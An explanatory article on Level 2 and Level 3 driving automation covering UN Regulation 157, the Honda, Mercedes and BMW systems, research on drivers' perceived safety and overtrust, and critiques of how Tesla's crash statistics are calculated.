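# Perceived and objective safety in semi-automated driving, and the dispute over responsibility

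## Who drives at Level 2 and Level 3

In semi-automated driving, a car steers and controls its own speed but still depends on a human. It has two forms, Level 2 and Level 3. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals them to. Researchers who study either form distinguish perceived safety, how safe a driver feels, from objective safety, how often and how badly people are harmed. A driver who feels safer than they are may look away for too long. After a crash, it can be hard to settle whether the driver or the manufacturer is responsible, which depends first on what the driver was required to do at that moment.

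The driver's job can change within a single trip. BMW Group's *Road to autonomous driving* describes the Level 2 and Level 3 systems in the BMW 7 Series, which in 2024 became the first car approved to combine the two. Suppose a commuter joins a German motorway in one. On the slip road she steers, watches and reacts herself. At 120 km/h she switches on the Highway Assistant, a Level 2 system that works at up to 130 km/h. The car now steers, accelerates and brakes. She may take her hands off the wheel, but she must keep watching the road, and a camera checks that she does. Behind a slow lorry the car suggests a lane change, which she confirms by glancing at the exterior mirror. If the car drifts towards the lorry instead, she must notice and correct it, even without a warning.

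Then the traffic thickens and slows to 40 km/h. The display shows that the Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, is available, and she presses a button on the steering wheel to turn it on. The car steers and brakes as before, but its sensors now monitor the road too, and she reads her e-mail. If the vehicle in front brakes hard, the car has to react. Some minutes later roadworks appear, and the car alerts her with visual and acoustic signals that she must take over. It keeps driving for a few seconds while she puts the e-mail away and takes the wheel. If she does nothing, the car brakes to a controlled standstill, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023).

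### The levels and the two human roles

The levels come from J3016, a standard from the engineers' association SAE International, titled *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The six levels run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that drives itself wherever a person could). They differ in who does each of three tasks: steering and controlling speed, noticing and responding to other road users and obstacles, and the fallback, which is what somebody must do when the system fails or reaches its limits.

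At Level 2 the system controls both steering and speed, but it can recognise only some events on the road, so the driver has to detect the others and supervise the system. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task, including detection, and the human serves only as the fallback.

Both levels apply only within the system's operating conditions (technically, its "operational design domain"), which are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its maker designed it for. A typical set might be motorways in slow traffic and fair weather with clear lane markings. A Level 3 system must detect the limits of its operating conditions and not operate beyond them. SAE International does not require this of Level 2 systems, so the driver may have to recognise that a road is unsuitable.

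Three further terms describe the handover of control from car to driver. A takeover request is the car's signal that the driver must resume driving. The time budget is the time between that signal and when the driver must be in control. For Level 3, SAE International specifies only that the car can keep driving for "at least several seconds". A minimal risk manoeuvre is what the car does if nobody takes over, usually a controlled stop. The SAE definition of Level 3 does not guarantee one. A Level 3 car may be able to stop itself safely only in some circumstances, and a car that could always do so would be Level 4.

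Engineers often say the human in such systems is "in the loop", but the phrase covers two quite different jobs. The Level 2 driver supervises constantly, watching for hazards and system mistakes, and must act on both without waiting for a prompt. SAE International does not count a brief lapse by a Level 2 system as a system failure if it stems from a known limit of the design. The driver is therefore also responsible for catching silent failures, which the system neither detects nor announces. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, summarizes the role: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

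The Level 3 driver is a fallback. SAE International requires her to be "receptive", which is less than watching, and compares this to hearing and responding to a fire alarm without having monitored it. She must also respond to faults that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a burst tyre, even if no takeover request comes. She need not notice that the glass has dropped out of a door mirror or spot a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed. Level 3 therefore assumes, as Level 2 does not, that the car will detect when it needs help.

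The standard assigns these roles whether or not the driver can perform them. A Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep is still the fallback, although she can no longer act as one. The maker assigns the level according to how it intends people to use the system, and no outside test can establish it. A level therefore describes how driving is divided between the car and the human, not how well either performs. SAE International presents its categories as technical rather than legal, so liability is a separate matter. A higher level also does not mean a better system. In the BMW, the Level 2 system could be used at more than twice the driving speed of the Level 3 system.

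### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The SAE standard defines terms but imposes no duties. For many countries, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets those duties. It governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, the type of Level 3 system that drives a car along a motorway. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties. It allows these systems only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

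The first version capped speed at 60 km/h, which limited motorway use to congested traffic. In June 2022 the responsible UN forum adopted an amendment that raised the cap to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). The amendment took effect on 4 January 2023 and allows a system to exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. The likely reason is that a car standing in a live lane is far more dangerous in fast traffic than in a jam.

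Emergencies stay with the car. If another vehicle cuts in ahead at a steady, lower speed, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, at the moment of intrusion into the lane, exceeds

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the closing speed. The time to collision is the gap between the two vehicles divided by that speed. The first term is the value at which braking at 6 m/s² only just sheds the closing speed before contact, and the second adds a margin. At a closing speed of 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) the threshold comes to about 0.8 seconds. The duty applies if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The regulation accepts that a system may not manage to avoid every later or sharper cut-in, but even then it must not switch itself off and leave the driver with the problem.

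Takeover requests are for situations that develop more slowly. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the request must come as soon as the system detects the problem. It begins with a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration, and the car's own screens must stop showing any film or e-mail, though the car cannot interrupt the use of a phone or a book. The warning must escalate within four seconds and from then on include a vibration or similar cue, unless the car is stationary. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request starts before beginning its minimal risk manoeuvre.

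This is the source of the "10-second rule", which people often overstate. The text requires the car to wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, unless a severe failure of the system or the vehicle allows it to start at once. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, a review from Virginia Tech (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025), describes the rule more broadly, as a requirement to provide at least ten seconds for the transition of control. The rule also doesn't guarantee ten seconds of clear road. In that time a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. If an obstacle comes into sensor range closer than that, the car has to slow down or make an emergency manoeuvre while the request is still running. Experiments have to establish whether ten seconds is enough for a driver who has been reading.

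Once the minimal risk manoeuvre begins, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds and another 163 metres. A car approaching a planned event at that speed would therefore have to issue its request more than half a kilometre ahead, unless it slowed down beforehand.

The regulation also requires the system to check that someone is available to take over. The system must issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. Unless it has detected at least two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it gives a distinctive warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request. These checks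 can tell whether a driver is awake, but they are a weak guide to whether she has any awareness of the traffic around her.

When the driver takes the wheel after a request to take over, the system may switch off only after confirming that her eyes or head are turned to the road or the mirrors. It may not then switch to a Level 2 mode automatically. After the roadworks, the commuter in the BMW would have to steer and control the speed herself until she chose to turn on a driving system again.

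### The Honda, Mercedes and BMW systems

Three makers have sold Level 3 cars to the public. Honda was first, with Traffic Jam Pilot in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada. BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3 in Germany in 2024. The table follows Hua and colleagues' comparison of the three, except that the higher Mercedes speed comes from heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, which dates it to the end of 2024, and the description of BMW's takeover warning comes from BMW Group.

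| | Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Mercedes Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | About 50 km/h; starts below about 30 km/h | 60 km/h at launch, later 95 km/h in Germany; 40 mph (64 km/h) in the US | 60 km/h |
| Takeover warning | Indicator lights turn orange and blink; warning escalates | Messages on two screens, red lights on the wheel, a chime, a tightening seat belt | Visual and acoustic signals |
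| Time before the car stops itself | Undisclosed; estimate of 5–10 s | 10 s | Undisclosed; estimate of up to 10 s |
| Fallback stop | Moves to the outermost lane or the shoulder where there is one | Stops in its lane with hazard lights on and calls emergency services | Stops in its lane with hazard lights on |

The reviewers guessed the times for Honda and BMW. If BMW's approval rests on Regulation 157, ten seconds should be its minimum, except in severe failures, not the maximum that "up to" implies.

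The designs differ most in the fallback stop. Only Honda's car, the slowest of the three, tries to leave the traffic lane. The in-lane stop that Hua and colleagues describe for Mercedes fits the 60 km/h version. Under Regulation 157, a 95 km/h version must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, but Mercedes-Benz describes only increasingly urgent prompts and then a controlled standstill with hazard lights. According to heise online's earlier report *Autonomous driving*, Drive Pilot could use the higher speed only in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle. No maker has come near the 130 km/h that the regulation has allowed since 2023.

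### The market in late 2026

By early 2026 BMW and Mercedes had both decided to drop Level 3 from their flagships. Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class, and BMW then left it out of the revised 7 Series, citing limited customer benefit and weak demand, according to heise online. Electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* reports that the BMW option needed costly lidar (laser-based) sensors and cost the buyer €6,000, yet did not work at normal motorway speeds. BMW sells its newer Level 2 package for €1,450 in the iX3, and its approval lets the company offer the system in 60 countries. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had also weighed the difficulty of certifying Level 3 state by state in the US. It is still working on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

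The industry calls the replacements "Level 2+" or "Level 2++". SAE International rejects fractional and qualified levels, and under its definitions these systems are Level 2. They can change lanes, and some can follow a route through city traffic, but the driver must still supervise them constantly.

China has moved cautiously towards Level 3. Its industry ministry licensed the first two Level 3 models on 15 December 2025, for designated areas of Beijing and Chongqing, according to 郑 (2026) in *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单*. Volkswagen has since received permission for Level 3 road trials in Hefei, according to Vimal (2026) in *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China*. Ordinary Chinese buyers can still only get systems at Level 2 or below.

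In the US, General Motors plans to let drivers take their eyes off the road on motorways, starting with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, rejects the usual Level 3 label, saying "We are not developing L3 autonomy" (quoted in Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). He distinguishes systems that need a human ready to take over from those that do not, and says GM intends to skip the first kind. According to reports from 2025, the driver would still take over for off-ramps and complex city streets. That alone would not make the system Level 3, since a Level 4 motorway system can also leave the rest of the journey to a human. Under the SAE definitions, a Level 4 system must always be able to bring the car to a safe stop if the driver ignores a request to take over, while a Level 3 system need not.

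Level 2 systems have become common. Hua and colleagues put worldwide sales of cars with such systems at 11.2 million in 2020. In July 2026 a Chinese official said that 70.5% of new cars in China that year had them, and that 34.2% of new cars could assist with navigation in cities. Nearly everyone who uses semi-automated driving today therefore has to supervise a car that needs correcting less and less often.

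## What it means to feel safe in a partly automated car

A driver supervising a car that seldom needs correcting must keep deciding how closely to watch it, and her decision depends partly on how safe she feels. Perceived safety is that feeling, regardless of the actual chance of a crash. Researchers define it in different ways. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021) quotes one definition based on a belief about how the car will affect one's well-being, and another based on feeling relaxed and comfortable. Such definitions overlap with trust, reliance, comfort and perceived risk, but a driver can feel safe or unsafe independently of each.

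### Trust, reliance, comfort and perceived risk

Trust is the belief that the system will do its task. A driver can trust the car and still be afraid, because other things could also hurt her. *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) reports interviews with 103 drivers of Teslas with Level 2 systems. One admitted, "I probably never feel very safe in a car", and blamed a nervous temperament, which could cause fear even in someone who fully trusted the steering. A driver can also feel safe without trusting the system much. Another said, "I feel safe because I can take over at any time," which shows confidence in one's own reactions.

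Reliance is what drivers do because of their trust, such as looking away from the road. One of the Tesla drivers had written an entire e-mail at the wheel of a Model X, knowing that the camera was not monitoring them, but could not do so in a Model 3, where it was. The monitoring changed what the driver did but may not have changed how safe the driver felt.

Comfort is physical and mental ease. A commuter who reads e-mail in a traffic jam may feel sick from the stopping and starting without feeling in danger.

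Perceived risk is the hardest concept to separate from perceived safety. *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (He, Stapel and colleagues, 2022) treats the two as opposite ends of the same scale. Other researchers use "perceived risk" for a judgement about how likely a crash is and how bad it would be, which can differ from how safe a driver feels. For example, a driver may know that motorways have fewer crashes per kilometre than country roads and still feel more frightened at 130 km/h on a motorway than at 70 km/h on a winding lane.

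### How researchers measure the feeling

The simplest way to measure how safe people feel is to ask them. A study by He and colleagues compared asking with several alternatives in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Its 25 participants supervised a Level 2 system on a motorway while other cars cut in front of them or braked hard. After each event, the experimenter asked how dangerous it had been. Throughout the drive, participants pressed a sensor on the steering wheel, harder when they felt less safe, and a row of lights showed them how hard they were pressing. The researchers also recorded heartbeat, sweating, pupil size and use of the brakes.

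The pressure readings agreed well with the spoken ratings, and braking was a good sign of high perceived risk and low trust. The bodily signals were less useful. They can show that a person is aroused without showing that she is afraid. Pupil size tracked perceived risk only in the most critical events. Heart rate rose during the events, but He and colleagues found no link between the rise and how critical the event was. They also cite a 1964 study in which the rate of skin responses was 50 times higher during driving than during quiet sitting, but was unrelated to traffic conditions.

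Ratings therefore remain the main tool, despite known faults. People may give the answer they think is respectable, and a questionnaire after the drive mostly captures how they felt in the last few minutes. None of these methods can show whether the driver's feeling was justified.

### Klebelsberg's model

In 1977 the Innsbruck psychologist Dieter von Klebelsberg proposed a model of what happens when the feeling and the facts diverge. He had ordinary driving in mind. Klebelsberg (1986), in *A közlekedéspszichológia aktuális kutatási és alkalmazási problémái*, describes three quantities. Subjective safety is the degree of safety that a person assumes in a situation and acts on. Objective safety is the degree of safety that physical conditions provide, such as the grip of the road or the radius of a bend. The interaction of the two produces the resulting safety:

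- If subjective safety is lower than objective safety, the driver keeps a reserve.
- If they are equal, the driver stays just within the physical limits but has used up the whole reserve.
- If subjective safety is higher, the driver goes beyond the physical limits.

Klebelsberg's "objective safety" is narrower than objective safety in the usual sense, which concerns actual harm. His resulting safety comes closer to that.

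The model implies that an improvement can do harm if it raises perceived safety more than objective safety. Suppose a car starts to slide on a wet bend at 80 km/h, and a driver who thinks the limit is 75 takes the bend at 70. New tyres raise the real limit to 85. If she now believes the limit is 95 and drives at 90, she will slide off the road, even though the tyres have made the bend physically safer.

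Klebelsberg reports that, over five years on real roads, marked pedestrian crossings had considerably more accidents, relative to their use, than unmarked ones. He thinks the markings made pedestrians feel safer than they were, though accident counts do not measure what pedestrians felt. He also cites a 1976 study of studded winter tyres by Rumar and colleagues. On ice, drivers with studs went faster than drivers without them, but the extra grip more than made up for the extra speed, so they kept part of the added safety. On dry roads they drove no more slowly than the others, and Klebelsberg concludes that they were less safe there.

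A practical weakness of the model is that felt safety and actual safety have no common unit, so researchers cannot subtract a rating of 4 out of 5 from a crash rate. Klebelsberg's group tried to address this for bends on one Austrian road by comparing how people drove them with how dangerous the same bends looked to people in a laboratory. Researchers would need a similar comparison to say how far a driver's sense of safety exceeds the actual safety.

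In Klebelsberg's model, drivers use up their reserve mostly through speed. A Level 2 driver can also use it up through inattention, which the model does not account for. Since she is the only safeguard if the system fails without warning, each long glance away from the road makes the drive less safe, even at a constant speed.

### Wilde's risk homeostasis theory

The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim in his 1982 theory of risk homeostasis. According to the theory, each road user has a target level of risk, which is the amount she will accept for the benefits of driving as she does. She compares the risk she perceives with this target and adjusts her driving until they match, much as a thermostat regulates heat. If her brakes improve, she drives faster or follows more closely. Across a population, accident losses per head should then gradually return to their old level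 unless people lower their target.

Both theories explain why a technical improvement may disappoint, but they differ in how much of it drivers offset by driving less cautiously. Klebelsberg leaves this open, so a measure may bring a full gain in safety, a partial gain or a loss. Wilde expects drivers to offset all of it in the long run. To make driving safer, Klebelsberg would correct drivers' impression of the danger, whereas Wilde would change how much danger they are willing to accept, for example by rewarding accident-free years.

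The main criticism of Wilde's theory is that compensation is usually incomplete, as with studded tyres on ice. Hackenfort (2012), in *Psychologische Sicherheitsforschung*, reports evidence on both sides. Research on anti-lock brakes in the early 1990s found no safety gain and an increase in some types of accident, which the researchers put down to riskier driving. A Scandinavian project found that when roads were dry, those in poor condition had fewer accidents than those in good condition, as Wilde would expect. When roads were wet, however, those in poor condition had more accidents. Drivers who compensated fully would have slowed down enough to prevent that.

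The mechanism is also questionable because crashes are so rare that a driver can hardly sense whether her chance of one has halved, and she cannot correct for a change she does not notice. Wilde's defenders can always reply that her target level of risk has shifted, but nobody observes that target directly, so the reply makes the theory hard to test.

It is safer to assume that drivers of semi-automated cars, too, will offset part of the safety benefit by driving less carefully. Drivers seem most likely to adapt to a safety measure when they notice it, feel its effects at once and gain some new freedom from it. A car that steers itself meets these conditions better than most safety measures do.

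### The 2021 survey of Level 2 users

Nordhoff and colleagues ran their survey between November 2020 and January 2021, when Level 2 cars generally required the driver to keep a hand on the wheel. They left QR codes at Tesla charging stations in the Netherlands, posted links in owners' forums and on social media, and e-mailed employees of Toyota Motor Europe, which is also listed among the authors' affiliations. They kept 1,137 of the 1,557 completed questionnaires. Four in five respondents were men, and Tesla and Toyota together accounted for 60% of the cars. Only about 600 to 650 people answered each attitude question. Some of them may not have had a Level 2 car, because a car qualified if it had lane-departure warning plus either adaptive cruise control or lane keeping.

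| Statement | Mean (1–5) | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Feels safe most of the time | 4.22 | 87% |
| Feels relaxed most of the time | 4.07 | 82% |
| Feels anxious most of the time | 1.94 | 8% |
| Trusts the car to keep its speed and distance | 4.41 | 89% |
| Trusts the car to stay centred in its lane | 3.89 | 72% |
| Can trust the car in general | 3.97 | 77% |
| Would entrust a close relative's safety to the car | 3.86 | 70% |
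| Monitors the car's performance most of the time | 4.34 | 88% |

The 4.41 that often stands for "trust" in summaries of the survey concerns speed and distance only. General trust was lower, at 3.97.

Nordhoff and colleagues studied how feeling safe relates to trust by combining several questions into a score for each. Their perceived-safety score drew on statements about feeling safe, relaxed and anxious. The statement about feeling relaxed carried the most weight, so the score is close to a measure of calm. In their statistical model, a driver who was one standard deviation higher on perceived safety was 0.69 standard deviations higher on trust. The plain correlation between the two was 0.45, so they share about a fifth of their variation (0.45² ≈ 0.20). The model's figure is higher partly because it allows for noise in the individual questions. Feeling safe had no direct link with how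 often people used the system, and the model connected the two only through trust.

Willing users are a poor guide to drivers in general. Most respondents came from places that attract enthusiasts, and drivers who had switched the system off because it frightened them had little reason to take part. Nordhoff and colleagues had no crash records or driving data to compare with the ratings, so they could not tell whether the average of 4.22 reflected overconfidence or was well founded. The ratings also do not cover the rare moments when the system fails, because the survey item was about feeling safe "most of the time."

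The survey also questioned each driver only once, so it cannot show whether trusting the car makes people feel safe or the reverse. Finally, people may overstate how carefully they drive. Even so, only 62% said they always monitored the road during partly automated driving, compared with 79% for manual driving.

### Drivers who admit overtrust

Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker interviewed drivers between February and June 2022, and some described overtrust in themselves. All the participants used Tesla's Autopilot, and most also used Full Self-Driving Beta, a Level 2 system that could handle city streets. The driver whose admission gives the paper its title also said, "I use it too liberally". Another felt safe enough to "take my eyes off the road for a couple minutes". A third said, "I feel safe enough to become complacent."

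Ignorance explains little of this misuse. Among respondents, 79% knew that Autopilot does not make driving autonomous, and 90% knew that it required hands on the wheel. They also distinguished between Tesla's systems, with 93% trusting Autopilot but only 42% trusting Full Self-Driving Beta. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker conclude that correctly understanding the system's limits did not prevent misuse.

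The interviews cannot show how common such behaviour is, because the participants came from social media groups and personal referrals, 91% were men, and 30% were engineers. The researchers also did not check whether independent readers would sort the answers the same way. But people have little reason to falsely admit to careless driving, so these accounts are more credible than the survey respondents' reports of their own vigilance.

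From the interviews, the researchers built a model in which the driver judges that the car can handle a manoeuvre, comes to trust it and then feels safe. This reverses the order in the 2021 survey, where feeling safe led to trust. Neither study tested the order, and trust and feeling safe may well influence each other.

### What makes a car feel safe

In the experiment by He and colleagues, the movement of nearby vehicles relative to the driver's own car explained most of the variation in perceived risk. Tesla drivers complained that their cars passed too close to lorries. They felt safer when the car behaved predictably or like a human driver, and when the screen showed what the car had detected.

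Having driver assistance may itself make people feel safer. In *Safe on the road*, Hagl and Kouabenan (2020) asked 101 drivers about risky situations. Those who used driver assistance thought an accident was less likely and felt more in control of the risk than those who did not. Hagl and Kouabenan warn of a false sense of control. However, comparing users with non-users cannot show that the technology caused the difference, because confident drivers may be more likely to use it.

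Smoothness is another likely cue. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people used a simulator with a virtual-reality headset to overtake slower traffic on a country road. The car held 50 km/h and did part of the steering. In every automated run, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the collision. After each run, participants rated how safe they had felt from 1 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with measures including jerk, which is how abruptly the car's acceleration changes. Less jerk went with feeling safer (a slope of −0.22).

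This result is tentative because it was one of nearly fifty unpredicted relationships that were tested without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, two or three would be expected to appear by chance. The simulator did not move, so participants saw the jerk but did not feel it. Jerk also may not have caused the fright, because an emergency swerve around a motorcyclist produces both.

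If the link is real, it matters because smoothness is an incomplete guide to safety. It reflects how well the car carries out a manoeuvre, not whether the sensors have detected a motorcyclist. The ride may be smooth right up to a silent failure. George and colleagues found no link between feeling safe and how near the car came to a collision, although their sample of 24 people was too small to rule one out. Drivers who reacted later to the failure reported a greater sense of control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

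### When the feeling is too low

A driver can also feel less safe than she is. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker expect such drivers to switch the system off or avoid it, and one participant described doing so wherever the car felt unsafe. FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026), a report from a federation of motoring clubs, lists acceptance and trust among the key factors in whether driver assistance improves safety as much as it could. Fear may also lead drivers to intervene needlessly. For example, braking sharply while the car is handling a merge correctly creates a hazard for whoever is behind.

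Needless fear of partly automated cars may do the most harm to people who find manual driving difficult, because it could keep them from using a system that might help them. One older Tesla driver, whose reflexes had slowed and whose eyesight and hearing had worsened, felt safer with the system than without it. However, the same impairments could make it harder for such drivers to step in when the system fails.

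Some fears are reasonable. One participant found Autopilot frightening at first because the following distance was set to 1, which left too small a gap to the car ahead. After increasing the gap by changing the setting to 6, the same driver called using Autopilot "absolutely the best thing possible".

In Klebelsberg's model, any surplus of objective over subjective safety is a useful reserve, so the model does not account for the harm of excessive fear. That makes sense for a bend in the road, where a timid driver slows down. But a timid driver can switch off a Level 2 system and lose whatever protection it gave her. How much protection that is depends on whether the system prevents crashes.

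## How the actual safety of these cars is measured

It is hard to establish whether a Level 2 system prevents crashes, partly because people use "the safety of the car" for three different quantities:

- The safety of the software alone is how often it would crash if nobody intervened.
- The safety of the software with its human is how often cars crash while the system is on and a driver is supervising it.
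- The safety of the whole fleet is how often cars that have the system crash in all their driving, with it on or off, compared with ordinary cars.

Software can become safer on its own while the combination of software and driver becomes less safe. Suppose the software makes one mistake every 10,000 miles that would end in a crash, and drivers catch 99 out of 100. The cars then crash once every million miles with the system on. An update halves the number of mistakes, to one every 20,000 miles, but drivers relax and catch only 97 out of 100. The cars now crash about once every 667,000 miles with the system on. If drivers use the system for only a tenth of their mileage, neither change will have much effect on the fleet's overall crash rate.

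Crash records show how safe the software is on its own only when no human is supervising it, as in Waymo's Level 4 robotaxis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. IIHS is a research body funded by US insurers. The figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

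In Level 2 cars, drivers correct most of the software's mistakes before they cause a crash, so those mistakes don't appear in crash records. The nearest substitute for crash data is the distance driven between interventions, but drivers sometimes intervene when they don't need to and sometimes fail to when they should. Tesla displayed this figure for its Full Self-Driving system on screens in a Utah office, where a former employee told Reuters (2026) it "would go up and down like the stock market".

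### What distorts crashes per mile

The usual measure of how safe the software and driver are together is the number of crashes with the system on divided by the miles driven with it on. Manufacturers often publish the inverse, miles per crash. Both figures mislead if the types of miles, drivers, cars or crashes differ from those in the comparison group.

Road type has a large effect on crash rates. Cicchino (2024) points out in *Convenience or safety system* that interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the US in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. Interstates therefore had about a third as many crashes per mile as other roads. A system that people use mostly on motorways will look safe even if it does not make driving safer.

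Crash rates also vary with driver age. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) draws on a US study that recorded 3,500 people driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. Drivers aged 16 to 24 had 1,413 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 501 for those aged 40 to 54. The younger group made up 12% of licensed drivers but only 0.7% of Tesla owners.

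The cars also differ in age. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, according to figures Reuters obtained from S&P Global Mobility. Many older cars lack automatic emergency braking, so a new car of any make should compare well with them.

Crash rates can differ nearly a hundredfold depending on what counts as a crash. After weighting by age, drivers in the 2012–2014 study had, per 100 million miles, 27 crashes in which an airbag deployed, 668 that were severe or police-reportable, and 2,602 of any kind. Rates for automated cars and other cars are comparable only if both use the same definition.

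Drivers often take over just before impact, so crash counts need a rule for how recently the system must have been on. Tesla counts a crash if the system was on within five seconds before impact, while US reporting rules use 30 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels 156 metres in five seconds and 939 metres in 30. The shorter window can miss crashes that began with a system error, and the longer one can include crashes unrelated to the system.

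Drivers also choose when to use the system. As Goodall notes, they often turn Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a motorway. Both are riskier than staying in lane, so the more difficult miles count as manual driving.

### Goodall's correction of Tesla's figures

Noah Goodall, of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, analysed Tesla's quarterly safety reports for July 2018 to March 2021. The reports gave the miles per crash for Teslas on Autopilot and for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as emergency braking, switched on. Over the eleven quarters, the crash rate was on average 43% lower on Autopilot. Goodall calculated how much of this difference was due to road type.

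Goodall took the road mix from a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which he treated as freeways, accounted for 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles. In a larger study of 3,500 drivers, crashes were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them. Goodall assumed that this ratio held for Teslas in both modes. He then calculated what each mode's crash rate would be if 28% of its miles were on freeways, as in the larger study.

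In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures amount to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot. If r is the Autopilot rate on freeways, then

0.93r + 0.07 × 2.01r = 23.9,

which gives r = 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. With the average mix of roads, the rate becomes

0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6.

The manual rate barely changes, from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual driving already had nearly the average mix. The correction reduces Autopilot's advantage from 51% to 22% in that quarter, and from 43% to 10% over all eleven quarters. In two quarters of 2019, the corrected Autopilot rate was higher than the manual one.

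Correcting for the age of Tesla owners raised the crash rates by about 11%. Goodall applied the same ages to both modes, so the correction does not affect the gap between them, but it would matter in a comparison with the general public. He could not make that comparison because Tesla's threshold for counting a crash was too unclear.

The remaining 10% is not a reliable estimate of Autopilot's benefit. The road mix came from a small number of cars, many of them driven around Boston, and some roads with a 55 mph limit are not freeways. The result also depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01. The national interstate figures imply about 3.2, which under the same method would make Autopilot's crash rate roughly a quarter higher than the manual rate. Goodall calls Autopilot Level 3 in the abstract but classes it as Level 2 in the article, so none of this is evidence about Level 3.

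### Tesla's figures in 2026

Tesla's current reports cover Full Self-Driving (Supervised) but not Autopilot. In February 2026, Tesla counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the US and Canada, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) gives Tesla's US figures as of July. Teslas using the system went 5.5 million miles between major collisions, about two and a half times the 2.2 million miles for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. For minor collisions, the figures were 1.6 million and 717,000 miles.

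Tesla advertises a much bigger advantage over the average US driver. In 2025 its executives called the system ten times safer, and by May 2026 the claim on its website was seven times. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a pseudonymous critic of the company, reports that the figure was nine in November.

The best independent assessment is by Reuters, which had eleven traffic-safety researchers review Tesla's method. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag or similar restraint deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a former government statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison using airbag crashes on both sides, Tesla's advantage fell from tenfold to about threefold. That figure still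 combined Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, and Benedetti warned that it did not show the system to be three times safer, because Tesla's cars are newer than average and its drivers use the system mostly on highways. Ten of the eleven researchers regarded Tesla's report as misleading marketing.

Tesla argues that tow-away crashes are the closest match in severity among the federal databases it considered, because most police-reported crashes involve only property damage. But the tow-away database also records airbag deployments, so a closer match was available. Tesla argues more convincingly that the most valid comparison is with its own manually driven cars. That comparison removes most of the difference in vehicle age and applies the same definition of a crash to both groups.

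Road type also explains less of the gap than it did for Autopilot. By October 2026, 42% of Full Self-Driving miles were off highways, according to Motorhead. If Goodall's ratio and his road mix for manual driving still hold, correcting for road type would reduce the advantage only from 2.5 times to about 2.1 times. The remaining advantage could be a real benefit, but it could also exist because drivers turn the system off in difficult traffic or because the five-second window leaves out some crashes. Tesla keeps the underlying crash data secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much each explanation contributes.

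Critics can make the same mistakes and understate the cars' safety. In *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, Gioino (2026) compared Tesla's robotaxis, which had 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, with human drivers, who have one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The robotaxis' crash rate came out about four times as high, or more than eight times as high with a baseline of one crash every 500,000 miles. But the 14 crashes included contacts at 1 or 2 mph, which human drivers seldom report.

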